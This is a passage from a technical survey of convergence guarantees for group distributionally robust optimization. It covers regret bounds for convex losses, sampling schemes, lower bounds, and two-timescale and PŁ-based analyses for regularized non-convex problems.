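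The bonus also changes the problem, although the solution of the earlier two-group example stays at zero because of symmetry. With losses 2θ and −θ, the worst-group loss is still lowest at θ = 0, where the balancing weights are (⅓, ⅔). But the bonus allows unequal weights only if the losses differ, so the solution moves to θ = −(τ ln 2)/3. At τ = 0.1, this is −0.023, with a worst-group loss of 0.023 instead of 0. The stability calculation is local, so it guarantees only that small deviations from the solution die out. General proofs for regularized weights must also show that training gets close enough to the solution for this to apply.

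### PŁ conditions do not guarantee convergence

Local and global behaviour can differ even for objectives with much better curvature than these. Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, constructs a smooth function f on the square [−1, 1]² that satisfies the PŁ condition in both variables and whose only stationary point is a saddle point at the origin. From an open set of starting points, continuous-time descent-ascent with equal speeds for both players circles the origin forever.

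Close to the origin, up to a rescaling of the variables, the function is

f(x, y) = γx²/2 + xy − γy²/2, with γ ≈ 0.253.

Near the origin, the updates are x′ = −γx − y and y′ = x − γy, so the distance from the origin shrinks like exp(−γt). Further out, Mourrat deforms the function so that the updates conserve a quantity whose level curves are closed loops around the origin. The PŁ condition still holds because, in one dimension, it mainly requires the slope to be zero only at a point where the function curves the right way. It doesn't restrict how the slopes in x and y combine to turn the path.

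Periodic orbits can remain even when the condition in x is strengthened to strong convexity. Mourrat replaces f with exp(βf)/β for a large constant β, which makes the function strongly convex in x and keeps the PŁ condition in y. This multiplies both gradients by the same positive factor, exp(βf), which changes the speed along the orbits but not their paths. If the function were also strongly concave in y, the distance to the saddle point would always decrease, so periodic orbits could not exist.

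The result concerns exact gradients in continuous time. Mourrat expects it to extend to discrete steps but leaves the proof open. The constructed function is not a group DRO objective, which would be linear in the weights. The result shows that PŁ conditions do not in general guarantee convergence when both players move at equal speeds. Earlier work had proved convergence under the two-sided PŁ condition for updates in which one player moves sufficiently faster than the other.

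## Proofs for convex losses

In the game f = xy, the iterates of simultaneous updates drift away from the solution, but their average comes close to it when the step size is 1/√T. The average iterate also comes close to the solution in group DRO whenever the group losses are convex. Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009) proved this in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, for a broad class of games that includes minimizing the largest of m expected losses. Their argument bounds how much worse each player does than the best fixed choice would have done. The sum of the two bounds limits how far the average model's worst-group loss can be above the lowest achievable value.

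### The 1/√T rate step by step

Let Θ be the set of allowed models. The proof assumes that Θ is convex with diameter D, that every loss is convex in θ and lies between 0 and 1, and that every gradient has norm at most G. If a model step leaves Θ, the method moves θ back to the nearest point of Θ. Suppose for now that the gradients are exact, the updates are simultaneous and the weights start equal.

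A player's regret compares its results over T steps with those of the best fixed choice against the same moves by the opponent. For the model player, the regret is

R_θ = Σ_t F(θ_t, q_t) − min_θ Σ_t F(θ, q_t).

To bound it, take any fixed θ in Θ and write g_t for the gradient of F with respect to the model at (θ_t, q_t). Moving back to Θ cannot increase the distance to θ, so

‖θ_{t+1} − θ‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ‖² − 2η_θ g_t·(θ_t − θ) + η_θ²‖g_t‖².

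Convexity gives F(θ_t, q_t) − F(θ, q_t) ≤ g_t·(θ_t − θ). Substituting this and adding up all T steps cancels every distance except the first and the last, which leaves

R_θ ≤ D²/(2η_θ) + η_θG²T/2.

The adversary's regret is R_q = max_q Σ_t F(θ_t, q) − Σ_t F(θ_t, q_t). Here the KL divergence takes the place of the squared distance. Let v_t be the list of group losses at θ_t, and let Z_t = Σ_g q_{t,g} exp(η_q v_{t,g}) be the sum that rescales the weights. For any fixed q, the multiplicative-weight update gives

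KL(q‖q_t) − KL(q‖q_{t+1}) = η_q q·v_t − ln Z_t.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, gives ln Z_t ≤ η_q q_t·v_t + η_q²/8. The divergence starts at no more than ln m and never becomes negative, so adding up the steps gives

R_q ≤ (ln m)/η_q + η_qT/8.

Now let θ̄ and q̄ be the averages of the models and of the weights. Because F is convex in θ, F(θ̄, q) is at most the average of F(θ_t, q). Because F is linear in q, F(θ, q̄) equals the average of F(θ, q_t). When the two regrets are added, the terms F(θ_t, q_t) cancel, and

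max_q F(θ̄, q) − min_θ F(θ, q̄) ≤ (R_θ + R_q)/T ≤ D²/(2η_θT) + η_θG²/2 + (ln m)/(η_qT) + η_q/8.

The left-hand side is the usual upper bound on the worst-group gap. On the right-hand side, each step size appears in one term that decreases as the step size grows and one that increases. Setting η_θ = D/(G√T) and η_q = √(8 ln m/T) minimizes the right-hand side, which then equals (DG + √(½ ln m))/√T.

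For the two groups with losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ, D is 2 and G is 1. The losses range from 0 to 2, so the adversary's term in the bound is twice what it would be for losses between 0 and 1, and its best step size is half as large. With T = 10,000, the step sizes are η_θ = 0.02 and η_q = 0.012, and the average model's worst-group loss is within 0.032 of the minimum.

The timescale ratio in this proof is G√(8 ln m)/D, which does not depend on T, so with convex losses neither player has to become ever faster than the other as the target accuracy tightens. The bound is also fairly insensitive to mistuning. A step size that is ten times too large or too small multiplies its own player's share of the bound by about five. But both step sizes must shrink as the run gets longer, because with constant step sizes the terms η_θG²/2 and η_q/8 remain however many steps the method takes.

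### Noisy gradients

With mini-batches, the same inequalities hold for the estimated gradients. The estimation errors average out for any θ and q chosen in advance, because each sample is independent of the current pair. But the worst group depends on θ̄, which depends on the errors. Suppose noise makes θ̄ equal to 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability in the two-group example. The expected value of F(θ̄, q) is then 1, the optimum, for any fixed weights q, but the expected worst-group loss is 1.1 because which group is worse depends on the sign of θ̄.

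Nemirovski and colleagues deal with this by adding an imaginary player to the proof, a device that Zhang and colleagues call the "ghost iterate". This player takes steps using only the errors in the gradient estimates. Its regret bound limits how strongly any fixed choice can line up with those errors, even a choice made after the run. The imaginary player's own position at each step does not depend on the next error, so that part averages to zero. This raises the constant but leaves the 1/√T rate intact. For the largest of m expected losses, the bound is

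2√(10(R²M_θ² + M_q² ln m)/T),

where R measures the size of the model domain, M_θ² bounds the mean squared length of the model's gradient estimate, and M_q² bounds the mean square of the largest estimated loss.

### The guarantee for the five-step algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues apply this theorem to their algorithm. Their Proposition 2 assumes that the loss of every example is convex, lies between 0 and B_ℓ and has gradients no longer than B_∇, and that Θ is convex and contains no model with norm above B_Θ. The average model then has an expected worst-group gap of at most

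2m√(10(B_Θ²B_∇² + B_ℓ² ln m)/T).

If all three bounds equal 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 153,000 steps for 4 groups and 85 million for 64. The paper's Waterbirds experiments use 4 groups, and a supplementary test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, uses 64. A standard Waterbirds run takes roughly 11,000 steps, which would only guarantee a gap of at most 0.37. This is a weak guarantee for a loss that never exceeds 1.

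The proof in their appendix does not quite cover the algorithm as written. The 2009 theorem requires a step that projects θ back onto Θ, and the five-step algorithm has none. The theorem also requires unbiased estimates of both gradients at the same pair (θ, q), but the algorithm updates the weight first and then uses the new weight with the same example. The projection is easy to add, and the shared example needs only a short extra argument.

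Suppose the algorithm draws group g. Its new weight exceeds the old weight q_g by at most q_g(exp(η_qB_ℓ) − 1), because rescaling can only lower the weight after the multiplication. In the proof's convention, the model's gradient estimate is m times the weight times the example's gradient, so the new weight changes the estimate by at most m q_g(exp(η_qB_ℓ) − 1)B_∇. Each group comes up with probability 1/m and the weights sum to one. The average change is therefore at most (exp(η_qB_ℓ) − 1)B_∇, or about η_qB_ℓB_∇ for a small step size. Since no two models in Θ are more than 2B_Θ apart, using the new weight adds at most about

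2η_qB_ℓB_∇B_Θ

to the expected gap. The theorem's step sizes are proportional to 1/√T, so this addition shrinks as fast as the original bound. With all bounds equal to 1 and 153,000 steps for 4 groups, η_q is 0.0029 and the guarantee rises from 0.1 to about 0.106. For 64 groups and 85 million steps, the increase is only 0.0005. Alternating updates on a shared example thus keep the 1/√T rate for convex losses.

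### Why uniform sampling costs a factor of m

The bound of Nemirovski and colleagues has no factor of m because their method observes all m losses at every step. Zhang and colleagues apply it to group DRO by drawing one example from each group. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap after T steps is at most 2√(10(G²D² + ln m)/T). The number of steps needed to reach a gap of ε grows only with ln m, but each step uses m examples, so the total number of examples is of order m(G²D² + log m)/ε².

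These bounds are on the expected gap, so a single run can do worse. Zhang and colleagues get a bound that covers 95% of runs by replacing the leading 2 with 15.4, which multiplies the number of steps needed for the same guarantee by about 59.

Each step can use a single example from a uniformly chosen group instead of m examples, but the estimated loss m f(θ; z) can then be as high as mB_ℓ. The proof's bound on the model's gradient estimate grows by the same factor of m. The error bound therefore grows by a factor of m, and the number of steps needed grows by m². Because each step uses 1/m as many examples, the total number of examples rises by a factor of m, to order m²(G²D² + log m)/ε².

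A more careful calculation removes this extra factor. What matters for multiplicative weights is the weighted mean square Σ_g q_g v_g², in which a large estimate for a group with little weight counts for little. For losses of at most 1, its average over the random draws is at most

Σ_g q_g × (1/m) × m² = m,

not m². As long as η_q m ≤ 1, the inequality eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x² can replace Hoeffding's lemma, and the adversary's expected regret against any fixed weighting is at most (ln m)/η_q + η_q mT. The step size √(ln m/(mT)) makes this 2√(mT ln m). The model's gradient estimate likewise has a mean squared length of at most mG². With the ghost iterates to handle the noise, uniform sampling then needs on the order of m(G²D² + log m)/ε² examples, as many as drawing from every group.

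The second factor of m in Proposition 2 is therefore a weakness of the proof, not of the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues say that the regret under uniform sampling grows at least linearly with m, but this growth is in the bound derived from the largest estimate. They also report that Carmon and Hausler reached m log m/ε² in 2022 by clipping very large values of the same estimates, which is consistent with the calculation above.

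### Drawing groups in proportion to their weights

Uniform sampling has a real cost for the model player. If almost all the weight is on one of 64 groups, 63 out of 64 draws give a gradient with practically no weight. Soma and colleagues avoid this waste by drawing group g with probability q_g. To keep the estimates unbiased, they change the scaling as well:

| | Uniform draws | Draws in proportion to q |
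|---|---|---|
| Probability of group g | 1/m | q_g |
| Model's gradient estimate | m q_g ∇f(θ; z) | ∇f(θ; z) |
| Estimated loss of the drawn group | m f(θ; z) | f(θ; z)/q_g |
| Mean squared length of the model's estimate | at most mG² | at most G² |
| Weighted mean square of the loss estimates, for losses up to 1 | at most m | at most m |

The last two rows show that the improvement comes entirely from the model's estimate. The adversary's update still uses only one group per step, and its noise has the same bound under both rules. Adding the two regrets gives an error of order √((G²D² + m log m)/T), so the number of groups no longer multiplies G²D².

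Dividing by q_g creates a new problem, because a small weight makes the estimated loss large. Suppose a group has weight 0.001 and the method draws an example from it with loss 1. The estimated loss is 1,000, and with η_q = 0.01 the weight is multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000. After rescaling, this single example has raised the weight from 0.001 to 0.96. Because the basic version's regret can vary so much between runs, Soma and colleagues used a more stable variant in their own experiments.

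Zhang and colleagues also found a gap in the proof. The bound of Soma and colleagues holds for any θ and q that do not depend on the run, but the worst-group gap uses the worst weighting for the returned model, which does depend on the run. As in the example where θ̄ is 0.1 or −0.1, a bound for each fixed weighting does not limit the expected worst-group loss.

Zhang and colleagues repair both problems with Exp3-IX, an algorithm for repeated choices in which a player sees only the result of the option it picked. It works with 1 − f(θ; z) instead of the loss, and multiplies the weight of the drawn group by

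exp(−η_q(1 − f(θ; z))/(q_g + γ)), with γ = η_q/2.

A low loss now reduces the group's weight, and a loss of 1 leaves it unchanged before rescaling. The exponent can never go below −2, however small q_g is, so no single example can cut a weight by more than a factor of about 7.4 before rescaling. The price is a small bias, since dividing by q_g + γ instead of q_g makes the estimates slightly too small. The expected gap is at most

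2DG√(5/T) + 3√(m ln m/T)

plus smaller terms, which means that (G²D² + m log m)/ε² examples are enough, up to a constant. This method keeps the multiplicative form of the weight update but changes both the sampling and the estimates, so its guarantee does not apply to standard group DRO code.

### A matching lower bound

Soma and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm that draws T examples, whether or not it uses gradients, there is a convex problem on which its expected gap is at least of order GD/√T + √(m/T). The GD/√T term is a classical limit that holds even for a single group.

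The √(m/T) part comes from a problem with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. Every example's loss includes a coin flip worth 0 or 1. The first m − 1 groups have loss δ(1 − θ) plus the flip, and the last group has loss δθ plus the flip. If all the coins are fair, θ = ½ is best. If the coin for one of the first m − 1 groups comes up 1 with probability ½ + δ, θ = 1 is best. For every θ, the expected worst-group loss is at least δ/4 above the optimum in one of these two cases, and at θ = ¾ it is exactly δ/4 above in both.

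An algorithm must therefore detect the biased coin, which takes about 1/δ² flips of that coin. It isn't told in advance which group has the biased coin, and at least one of the m − 1 candidates receives no more than T/(m − 1) draws on average. If T is much smaller than m/δ², the algorithm cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. Reaching an error of ε therefore requires on the order of m/ε² examples.

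The table below leaves out constants and uses m = 64, GD = 10 and ε = 0.1 for the example.

| Result | Examples needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, one uniform draw per step | m²(G²D² + log m)/ε² | 43 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, one draw from every group | m(G²D² + log m)/ε² | 667,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, one draw in proportion to q | (G²D² + m log m)/ε² | 37,000 |
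| Soma and colleagues, lower bound | (G²D² + m)/ε² | 16,000 |

The last two rows differ only by a factor of log m. Soma and colleagues remove it by replacing the entropy behind the multiplicative update with the Tsallis entropy, but their proof also covers only comparisons with a fixed θ and q. Zhang and colleagues point to a conjecture that this improvement is impossible when the opponent's moves depend on the player's past moves, as the model's updates do here.

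### When few groups compete to be the worst

The lower bound relies on groups whose losses are nearly equal. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) studies problems where the losses are not all nearly equal. It calls a problem (λ, β)-sparse if, for every model, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses each exceed the loss of every other group by at least λ. The set can differ between models.

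For example, add a third group with a constant loss of 0.7 to the groups with losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ. At θ = 0, the first two groups' losses exceed the third's by 0.3. At θ = 0.1, the losses are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, so the largest gap between consecutive losses is 0.2. The largest gap is at least 0.2 for every θ between −1 and 1, so the problem is (0.2, 2)-sparse and the adversary has to consider at most two groups at once.

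The algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues first draws a set of examples from every group, large enough to estimate all group losses for all models to within a fraction of λ. At each step, it uses these examples to find the groups that could currently be worst, and restricts the adversary to them. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of examples is

mn/λ² + (G²D² + β)/ε²,

where n is the number of model parameters. They also prove that the part with ε cannot be much smaller for problems of this kind.

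Whether this reduces the number of examples depends on the size of the model. For m = 64, β = 4, λ = 0.2, GD = 1 and ε = 0.01, the general bound is 650,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the same values and 10 parameters, the sparse method needs 16,000 examples for the setup and 50,000 for training. With 1,000 parameters, the setup alone needs 1.6 million. A variant of the method avoids the dependence on n when ε is much smaller than λ. The condition is also demanding because it must hold for every model in Θ, whereas Nguyen and colleagues checked it experimentally around the best model.

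### Finite datasets

All the results so far are stated in terms of fresh examples drawn from each group, and the number required includes a term that quadruples when ε halves. With a fixed dataset, a method can do better by occasionally computing the exact gradient over all the data. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024) do this with variance reduction in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*. Their algorithm, ALEG, stores the exact gradient at a recent pair (θ, q), called the snapshot. At later steps, it draws one example from every group and uses them to estimate only how much the gradient has changed since the snapshot. For smooth losses, this change is small while the pair stays near the snapshot, so the noise is small too.

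ALEG needs computation of order m√(n̄ log m)/ε to reach an error of ε, where n̄ is the average number of examples per group. The method that draws from every group without variance reduction needs order m log m/ε². Treating the data as one long list of examples, as earlier variance-reduced methods did, would take √m times more computation than ALEG. Unlike the methods described so far, ALEG requires smooth losses and uses two nested loops instead of one simple update.

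Ignoring constants, ALEG needs less computation when ε is below √(ln m/n̄), which is 0.034 for a dataset the size of Waterbirds and 0.007 for one the size of MultiNLI. At such accuracies, the optimization error may be smaller than the gap between the training objective and the true expected loss. The average loss over the 56 waterbirds on land can easily differ from the group's true expected loss by 0.1 if individual losses vary by about 1. Reducing the optimization error from 0.03 to 0.003 would do little to reduce that difference.

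### From the average to the last iterate

Nearly all these guarantees concern the average model, because the regret bounds limit only the sum of the errors over the run. The pair (θ, q) can therefore circle the solution forever, as long as the errors from good and bad steps balance. Convexity ensures that the average model's loss is no higher than the average loss of the models along the way. This can fail for non-convex losses. With the loss (θ² − 1)², the models θ = 1 and θ = −1 both have a loss of 0, but their average has a loss of 1.

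Nemirovski and colleagues show that averaging only the iterates from the later part of the run, with step sizes proportional to 1/√t, keeps the 1/√T rate. Zhang and colleagues use similar step sizes and a running weighted average to get a guarantee at every step t without fixing T in advance, though their bound has an extra factor of log t. Training usually returns the final model rather than an average, and a guarantee for that model needs a different proof.

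Zheng and colleagues obtained such a proof in July 2026 by adding a small quadratic with strength τ to the objective, as in the game f = xy. They apply this technique to extragradient and to the optimistic method, which reuses the gradient from the previous trial point and so needs only one new gradient per step. If T is known in advance, the final pair has a gap of order T^(−1/4). The quadratic shifts the solution, which adds a gap of order τ. Noise keeps the iterate at a distance of order √(η/τ) from the shifted solution, which is of order 1/(τ√T) when the final step size is about 2/(τT). Setting τ to T^(−1/4) balances these two errors and gives the rate.

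If T is unknown, the strength of the quadratic must decrease during the run. Zheng and colleagues decrease it as t^(−1/5) and the step size as t^(−3/5), which makes both errors of order t^(−1/5). This rate holds on general closed convex sets. The best earlier rate under comparable assumptions was about T^(−1/7) and required a known T and a bounded domain.

These differences are large in practice. If every constant were 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 would take 100 steps for an average with rate T^(−1/2), 10,000 for a final iterate with rate T^(−1/4) and 100,000 with rate T^(−1/5). At a rate of T^(−1/7), it would take 10 million steps.

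The new rates apply to group DRO with smooth convex losses because the simplex is a closed convex set. They do not apply to the multiplicative-weight update, because they are for two methods that instead move the weights by Euclidean steps and project them back onto the simplex.

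## Proofs for non-convex losses when the group weights are regularized

The convex proofs use convexity to bound the model player's regret and to show that the average model is no worse than the models it averages. Neither step works for non-convex losses. Proofs for this case usually treat the model's updates as approximate gradient descent on the worst-group loss. This requires the gradient of the objective to change gradually and the adversary's weights to stay close to the best ones for the current model. Subtracting a penalty for uneven weights from the objective helps with both.

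### The regularized group problem

Let u be the equal weighting, with 1/m on each group. A quadratic penalty of strength μ changes the game to

F_μ(θ, q) = Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) − (μ/2)‖q − u‖²,

which is strongly concave in q with constant μ. Write Ψ(θ) for its maximum over q, the penalized worst-group loss. Completing the square shows that the best weights q*(θ) are the point of the simplex nearest to u + L(θ)/μ, where L(θ) is the list of the m group losses. There is only one such point. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, so for any two models

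‖q*(θ₁) − q*(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖L(θ₁) − L(θ₂)‖/μ ≤ (ℓ/μ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ = κ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

The second inequality holds because L(θ) is the only part of the gradient with respect to q that depends on the model, and smoothness limits how fast L(θ) can change. The best weights therefore move at most κ times as far as the model does. For two groups with losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ and μ = 0.1, increasing θ from 0 to 0.05 moves the best weights from (½, ½) to (1, 0). Without the penalty, they would jump to (1, 0) as soon as θ rose above 0.

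The penalty is largest when all the weight is on one group, where it equals (μ/2)(1 − 1/m). Ψ therefore lies between Φ − (μ/2)(1 − 1/m) and Φ, the true worst-group loss.

An entropy bonus of strength τ has a similar effect. Setting the derivatives of Σ_g q_g L_g + τH(q) equal to a common constant gives weights proportional to exp(L_g/τ). Substituting these back gives the log-sum-exp function

τ ln Σ_g exp(L_g(θ)/τ).

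The sum is at least its largest term and at most m times that term, so this function lies between Φ(θ) and Φ(θ) + τ ln m. With losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 and τ = 0.5, it equals 2.085, below the upper bound of 2.549. The function exceeds Φ(θ) by the full τ ln m only when all the losses are equal. The equivalent KL penalty gives the same function minus τ ln m.

The entropy bonus is also strongly concave, with constant τ, but it is not smooth on the simplex. Its second derivative with respect to q_g is −τ/q_g, which is unbounded as q_g goes to zero. Suppose there are four groups, losses range from 0 to 1, and τ = 0.1. If one group has a loss of 0 and the others have a loss of 1, the optimal weight for that group is about exp(−10)/3. The curvature there is about 6,600, so κ would be about 66,000 even if the weights never went lower. Theorems that assume smoothness therefore suit the quadratic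 penalty much better.

### The proof for two-timescale updates

Lin and colleagues analyze simultaneous updates with projected Euclidean ascent on the weights. Their Theorem 4.4 uses the step sizes

η_θ = 1/(16(κ + 1)²ℓ) and η_q = 1/ℓ,

which give a timescale ratio of 16(κ + 1)². Suppose that Ψ starts at most Δ above its minimum, and let D be the diameter of the set of weights (√2 for the simplex). The proof is easiest to follow with exact gradients.

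By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of Ψ at θ equals the model gradient of F_μ at the best weights q*(θ). The method uses its current weights instead, so its gradient is wrong by at most ℓ‖q − q*(θ)‖. Write δ_t for the squared distance ‖q_t − q*(θ_t)‖². Since Ψ is smooth with constant 2κℓ, each model step satisfies the descent inequality

Ψ(θ_{t+1}) ≤ Ψ(θ_t) − (7/16)η_θ‖∇Ψ(θ_t)‖² + (9/16)η_θℓ²δ_t.

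The step lowers the objective as long as the current weights are close enough to the best ones.

The distance δ_t changes for two reasons. An ascent step multiplies the squared distance to the old best weights by at most 1 − 1/κ. Meanwhile, the model step moves the best weights by up to κ times its own length. Together these give

δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ))δ_t + 2κ³‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖².

Two of the three factors of κ come from squaring the movement of the best weights. The third comes from separating this movement from the old distance when squaring their sum, which also halves the rate of shrinkage.

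The squared length of the model step is at most 2η_θ²(‖∇Ψ(θ_t)‖² + ℓ²δ_t). With the chosen η_θ, the δ_t part is small enough that δ still shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − 1/(4κ) per step. Any contribution to δ therefore counts for at most 4κ steps in total, and adding up the whole run gives

Σ_t δ_t ≤ 4κD² + 16κ⁴η_θ² Σ_t ‖∇Ψ(θ_t)‖².

Substituting this into the descent inequality bounds the errors by 9κ⁴ℓ²η_θ³ Σ_t ‖∇Ψ(θ_t)‖² plus a fixed amount due to the starting weights. The chosen η_θ makes the first term at most (9/256)η_θ Σ_t ‖∇Ψ(θ_t)‖². The progress term is (112/256)η_θ times the same sum, so subtracting the first term leaves at least (103/256)η_θ times the sum.

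A rough calculation shows why the ratio is of order κ². If the gradient has length g, the best weights move by up to κη_θg per step. The current weights close about 1/(2κ) of their distance to the best weights per step, so they stay about 2κ²η_θg behind. This lag causes a gradient error of about 2κ²ℓη_θg. The error is a small fraction of g only if η_θ is well below 1/(κ²ℓ), and with the theorem's step size it is at most g/8.

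After T steps, the average of ‖∇Ψ(θ_t)‖² over the run is at most

(40(κ + 1)²ℓΔ + 6κℓ²D²)/T,

so O(κ²ε⁻²) gradient evaluations are enough to reach an average of ε². The method returns a model drawn at random from the run, because the bound is on the average and the last model may be worse. The result also says nothing about whether the weights settle down.

### Why the theorem needs large batches

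If each gradient is an average over a batch of M examples, noise increases the expected squared distance δ by at most σ²/(ℓ²M) at each ascent step. Each increase persists for about κ steps, so δ settles at a value of order κσ²/(ℓ²M), which corresponds to a squared gradient error of order κσ²/M.

Neither a longer run nor a smaller model step reduces this error, because η_q is fixed at 1/ℓ. Theorem 4.4 therefore uses batches of max{1, 48κσ²/ε²} examples, which reduces the error to order ε². The method still needs O(κ²ε⁻²) steps, so it uses O(κ³ε⁻⁴) evaluations in total.

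With a batch of one, the adversary has to average out the noise over time by taking smaller steps. Lin and colleagues report that their technique then gives O(κ³ε⁻⁵), without spelling out the calculation. It can be reconstructed from the same two inequalities, leaving out constants:

1. Noise in the weight updates causes a squared gradient error of κℓη_qσ². Keeping this below ε² requires η_q to be about ε²/(κℓσ²).
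2. Noise in the model updates moves the best weights by about κη_θσ per step. The weights take 1/(μη_q) steps to catch up, and the proof has to allow for all of these movements going in the same direction. The resulting gradient error is κ²σ(η_θ/η_q), so the timescale ratio has to be about κ²σ/ε.
3. These two conditions give η_θ = ε³/(κ³ℓσ³). A run needs Δ/(η_θε²) steps, which is κ³ℓΔσ³/ε⁵.

The extra factor of 1/ε comes from the second step. Random movements mostly cancel, but the proof uses only a bound on how far the best weights can move, so it can't account for the cancellation.

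### Tracking the adversary's shortfall instead

A different kind of argument uses the PŁ condition. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, Ha (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues proved in 2022 a bound of O(κ²ε⁻² + κ⁴σ²ε⁻⁴) for alternating updates. This bound holds with a fixed batch size and a timescale ratio of order κ².

One way to see where the κ⁴ comes from is to follow the adversary's shortfall, a = Ψ(θ) − F_μ(θ, q), instead of the distance between weightings. Under the PŁ condition, a noisy ascent step changes the expected shortfall from a to at most

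(1 − μη_q)a + ½ℓη_q²σ².

Noise therefore keeps the shortfall a near ½κη_qσ². The squared gradient error is at most 2κℓa, or about κ²ℓη_qσ², so keeping it of order ε² requires η_q of order ε²/(κ²ℓσ²). Dividing by κ² gives η_θ of order ε²/(κ⁴ℓσ²), and a run needs about κ⁴ℓΔσ²/ε⁴ steps.

The noise in the model step no longer multiplies the bound by 1/ε, because the shortfall is a smooth function of θ. To first order, unbiased errors in the step don't change the shortfall on average, so only a much smaller second-order effect remains. But this bound has one more factor of κ than the bound for large batches. If σ is 1, it is smaller than κ³ε⁻⁵ only when κ is below about 1/ε.

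In September 2026, Zhu, Xu and Ji, in *The Role of Gradient Modification in Heavy-Tailed Nonconvex Stochastic Min-Max Optimization*, still called it an open problem whether simultaneous updates could achieve ε⁻⁴ with a constant batch size and fixed step sizes under strong concavity. However, Ha proved the same bound for simultaneous updates as for alternating ones. This closes the gap between the two methods' dependence on ε when the maximizing variable is unconstrained. Group weights must stay in the simplex, so applying Ha's result to them requires an additional argument about the projection. Theorem 4.4 already covers the simplex.

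### What a smaller penalty costs

The table shows the tradeoff between the size of the penalty and both κ and the number of gradient evaluations, for four groups with ℓ = σ = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The evaluation counts leave out the constants in the bounds.

| μ | Largest change to the objective | κ | Ratio 16(κ + 1)² | Exact gradients, κ²/ε² | Large batches, κ³/ε⁴ | Batch of one, κ³/ε⁵ | Batch of one, κ⁴/ε⁴ |
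|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.038 | 10 | 1,936 | 10,000 | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 20 | 7,056 | 40,000 | 80 million | 800 million | 1.6 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 100 | 163,216 | 1 million | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |

Halving the penalty on the group weights multiplies the number of gradient computations by 4 with exact gradients, by 8 with large batches and by 16 under the PŁ bound. For comparison, a standard Waterbirds run computes about 1.4 million example gradients.

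The constants weaken the guarantees much further. At μ = 0.1, the proof with exact gradients requires about 500,000 steps instead of 10,000. With noise, it requires about a million steps with batches of 48,000, or 48 billion evaluations. Each batch is ten times the size of the entire Waterbirds training set, so computing the exact gradient of the training objective at every step would take less computation.

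These upper bounds hold for all smooth, strongly concave problems, but the regularized group problem is easier than most because F_μ has curvature μ in every direction of q. An exact ascent step of size 1/μ therefore reaches the best weights at once. If the weights are updated before the model, the model follows the gradient of Ψ. Since Ψ is smooth with constant 2κℓ, a model step of 1/(2κℓ) works, and the number of steps falls from order κ²/ε² to order κ/ε². The timescale ratio is still of order κ², but both step sizes are larger than in Theorem 4.4 by a factor of about κ. This shortcut requires accurate group losses, because with small batches such a large weight step would follow the noise in the loss estimates.

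### Multiplicative weights with an entropy bonus

Theorem 4.4 does not cover multiplicative weights. With an entropy bonus, however, their structure allows a similar argument for exact gradients. Before rescaling, the update is

ln q_g ← (1 − η_qτ) ln q_g + η_q L_g(θ).

For a fixed model, this converges to L_g(θ)/τ, which gives exactly the best weights after rescaling. Let e be the largest error in any of these unscaled log-weights, and suppose every group loss has a gradient of length at most G. A weight step multiplies e by 1 − η_qτ, and a model step adds at most G/τ times its own length. If the model's gradient has length g, e settles at no more than

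η_θGg/(η_qτ²).

An error of e in the log-weights changes the weighted gradient by at most Ge. A timescale ratio of 4G²/τ² therefore keeps the gradient error below about g/4. If the model step is also small enough for the smoothness of the log-sum-exp objective, summing the errors as before shows that the method reaches a gradient of length ε in a number of steps proportional to ε⁻².

The bound doesn't involve the curvature −τ/q_g, which made the smoothness constant large. For G = 1 and τ = 0.1, the ratio is 400. The two-group example needed a ratio of only about 5 for local stability, but this argument holds from any starting point. With noisy losses, η_q would also have to shrink with the target accuracy, because the variance of the log-weights is proportional to η_q.

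### Guarantees for a single run

The bounds with noise hold only in expectation. If the expected mean squared gradient is ε², Markov's inequality guarantees only that 99% of runs have a mean squared gradient below 100ε². Lowering the 99% threshold to ε² requires an expected value 100 times smaller, which takes 10,000 times as many evaluations because their number scales as ε⁻⁴.

High-probability bounds avoid most of this extra computation. Laguel and colleagues (2024), in *High-probability complexity guarantees for nonconvex minimax problems*, proved the first such bound for non-convex losses under the PŁ condition, for a modified alternating method with smoothing. *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (2025) gives the method's complexity as ε⁻⁴ + ε⁻² log(1/p), up to logarithmic factors, where p is the probability of failure. At ε = 0.1 and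 p = 0.01, the second term adds less than 5% to the first.

*High Probability Convergence Guarantees of Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent* (Ha, 2026) gave the first high-probability guarantees for SGDA without such modifications. The rates match the best known rates in expectation if the noise is subgaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. The result covers the PŁ condition as well as objectives that are only concave in the maximizing variable.

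Ha proved that SGDA cannot guarantee high-probability convergence in general when the noise has heavy tails. One extreme example can move the model so far that it does not recover in time. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, restores the guarantee.

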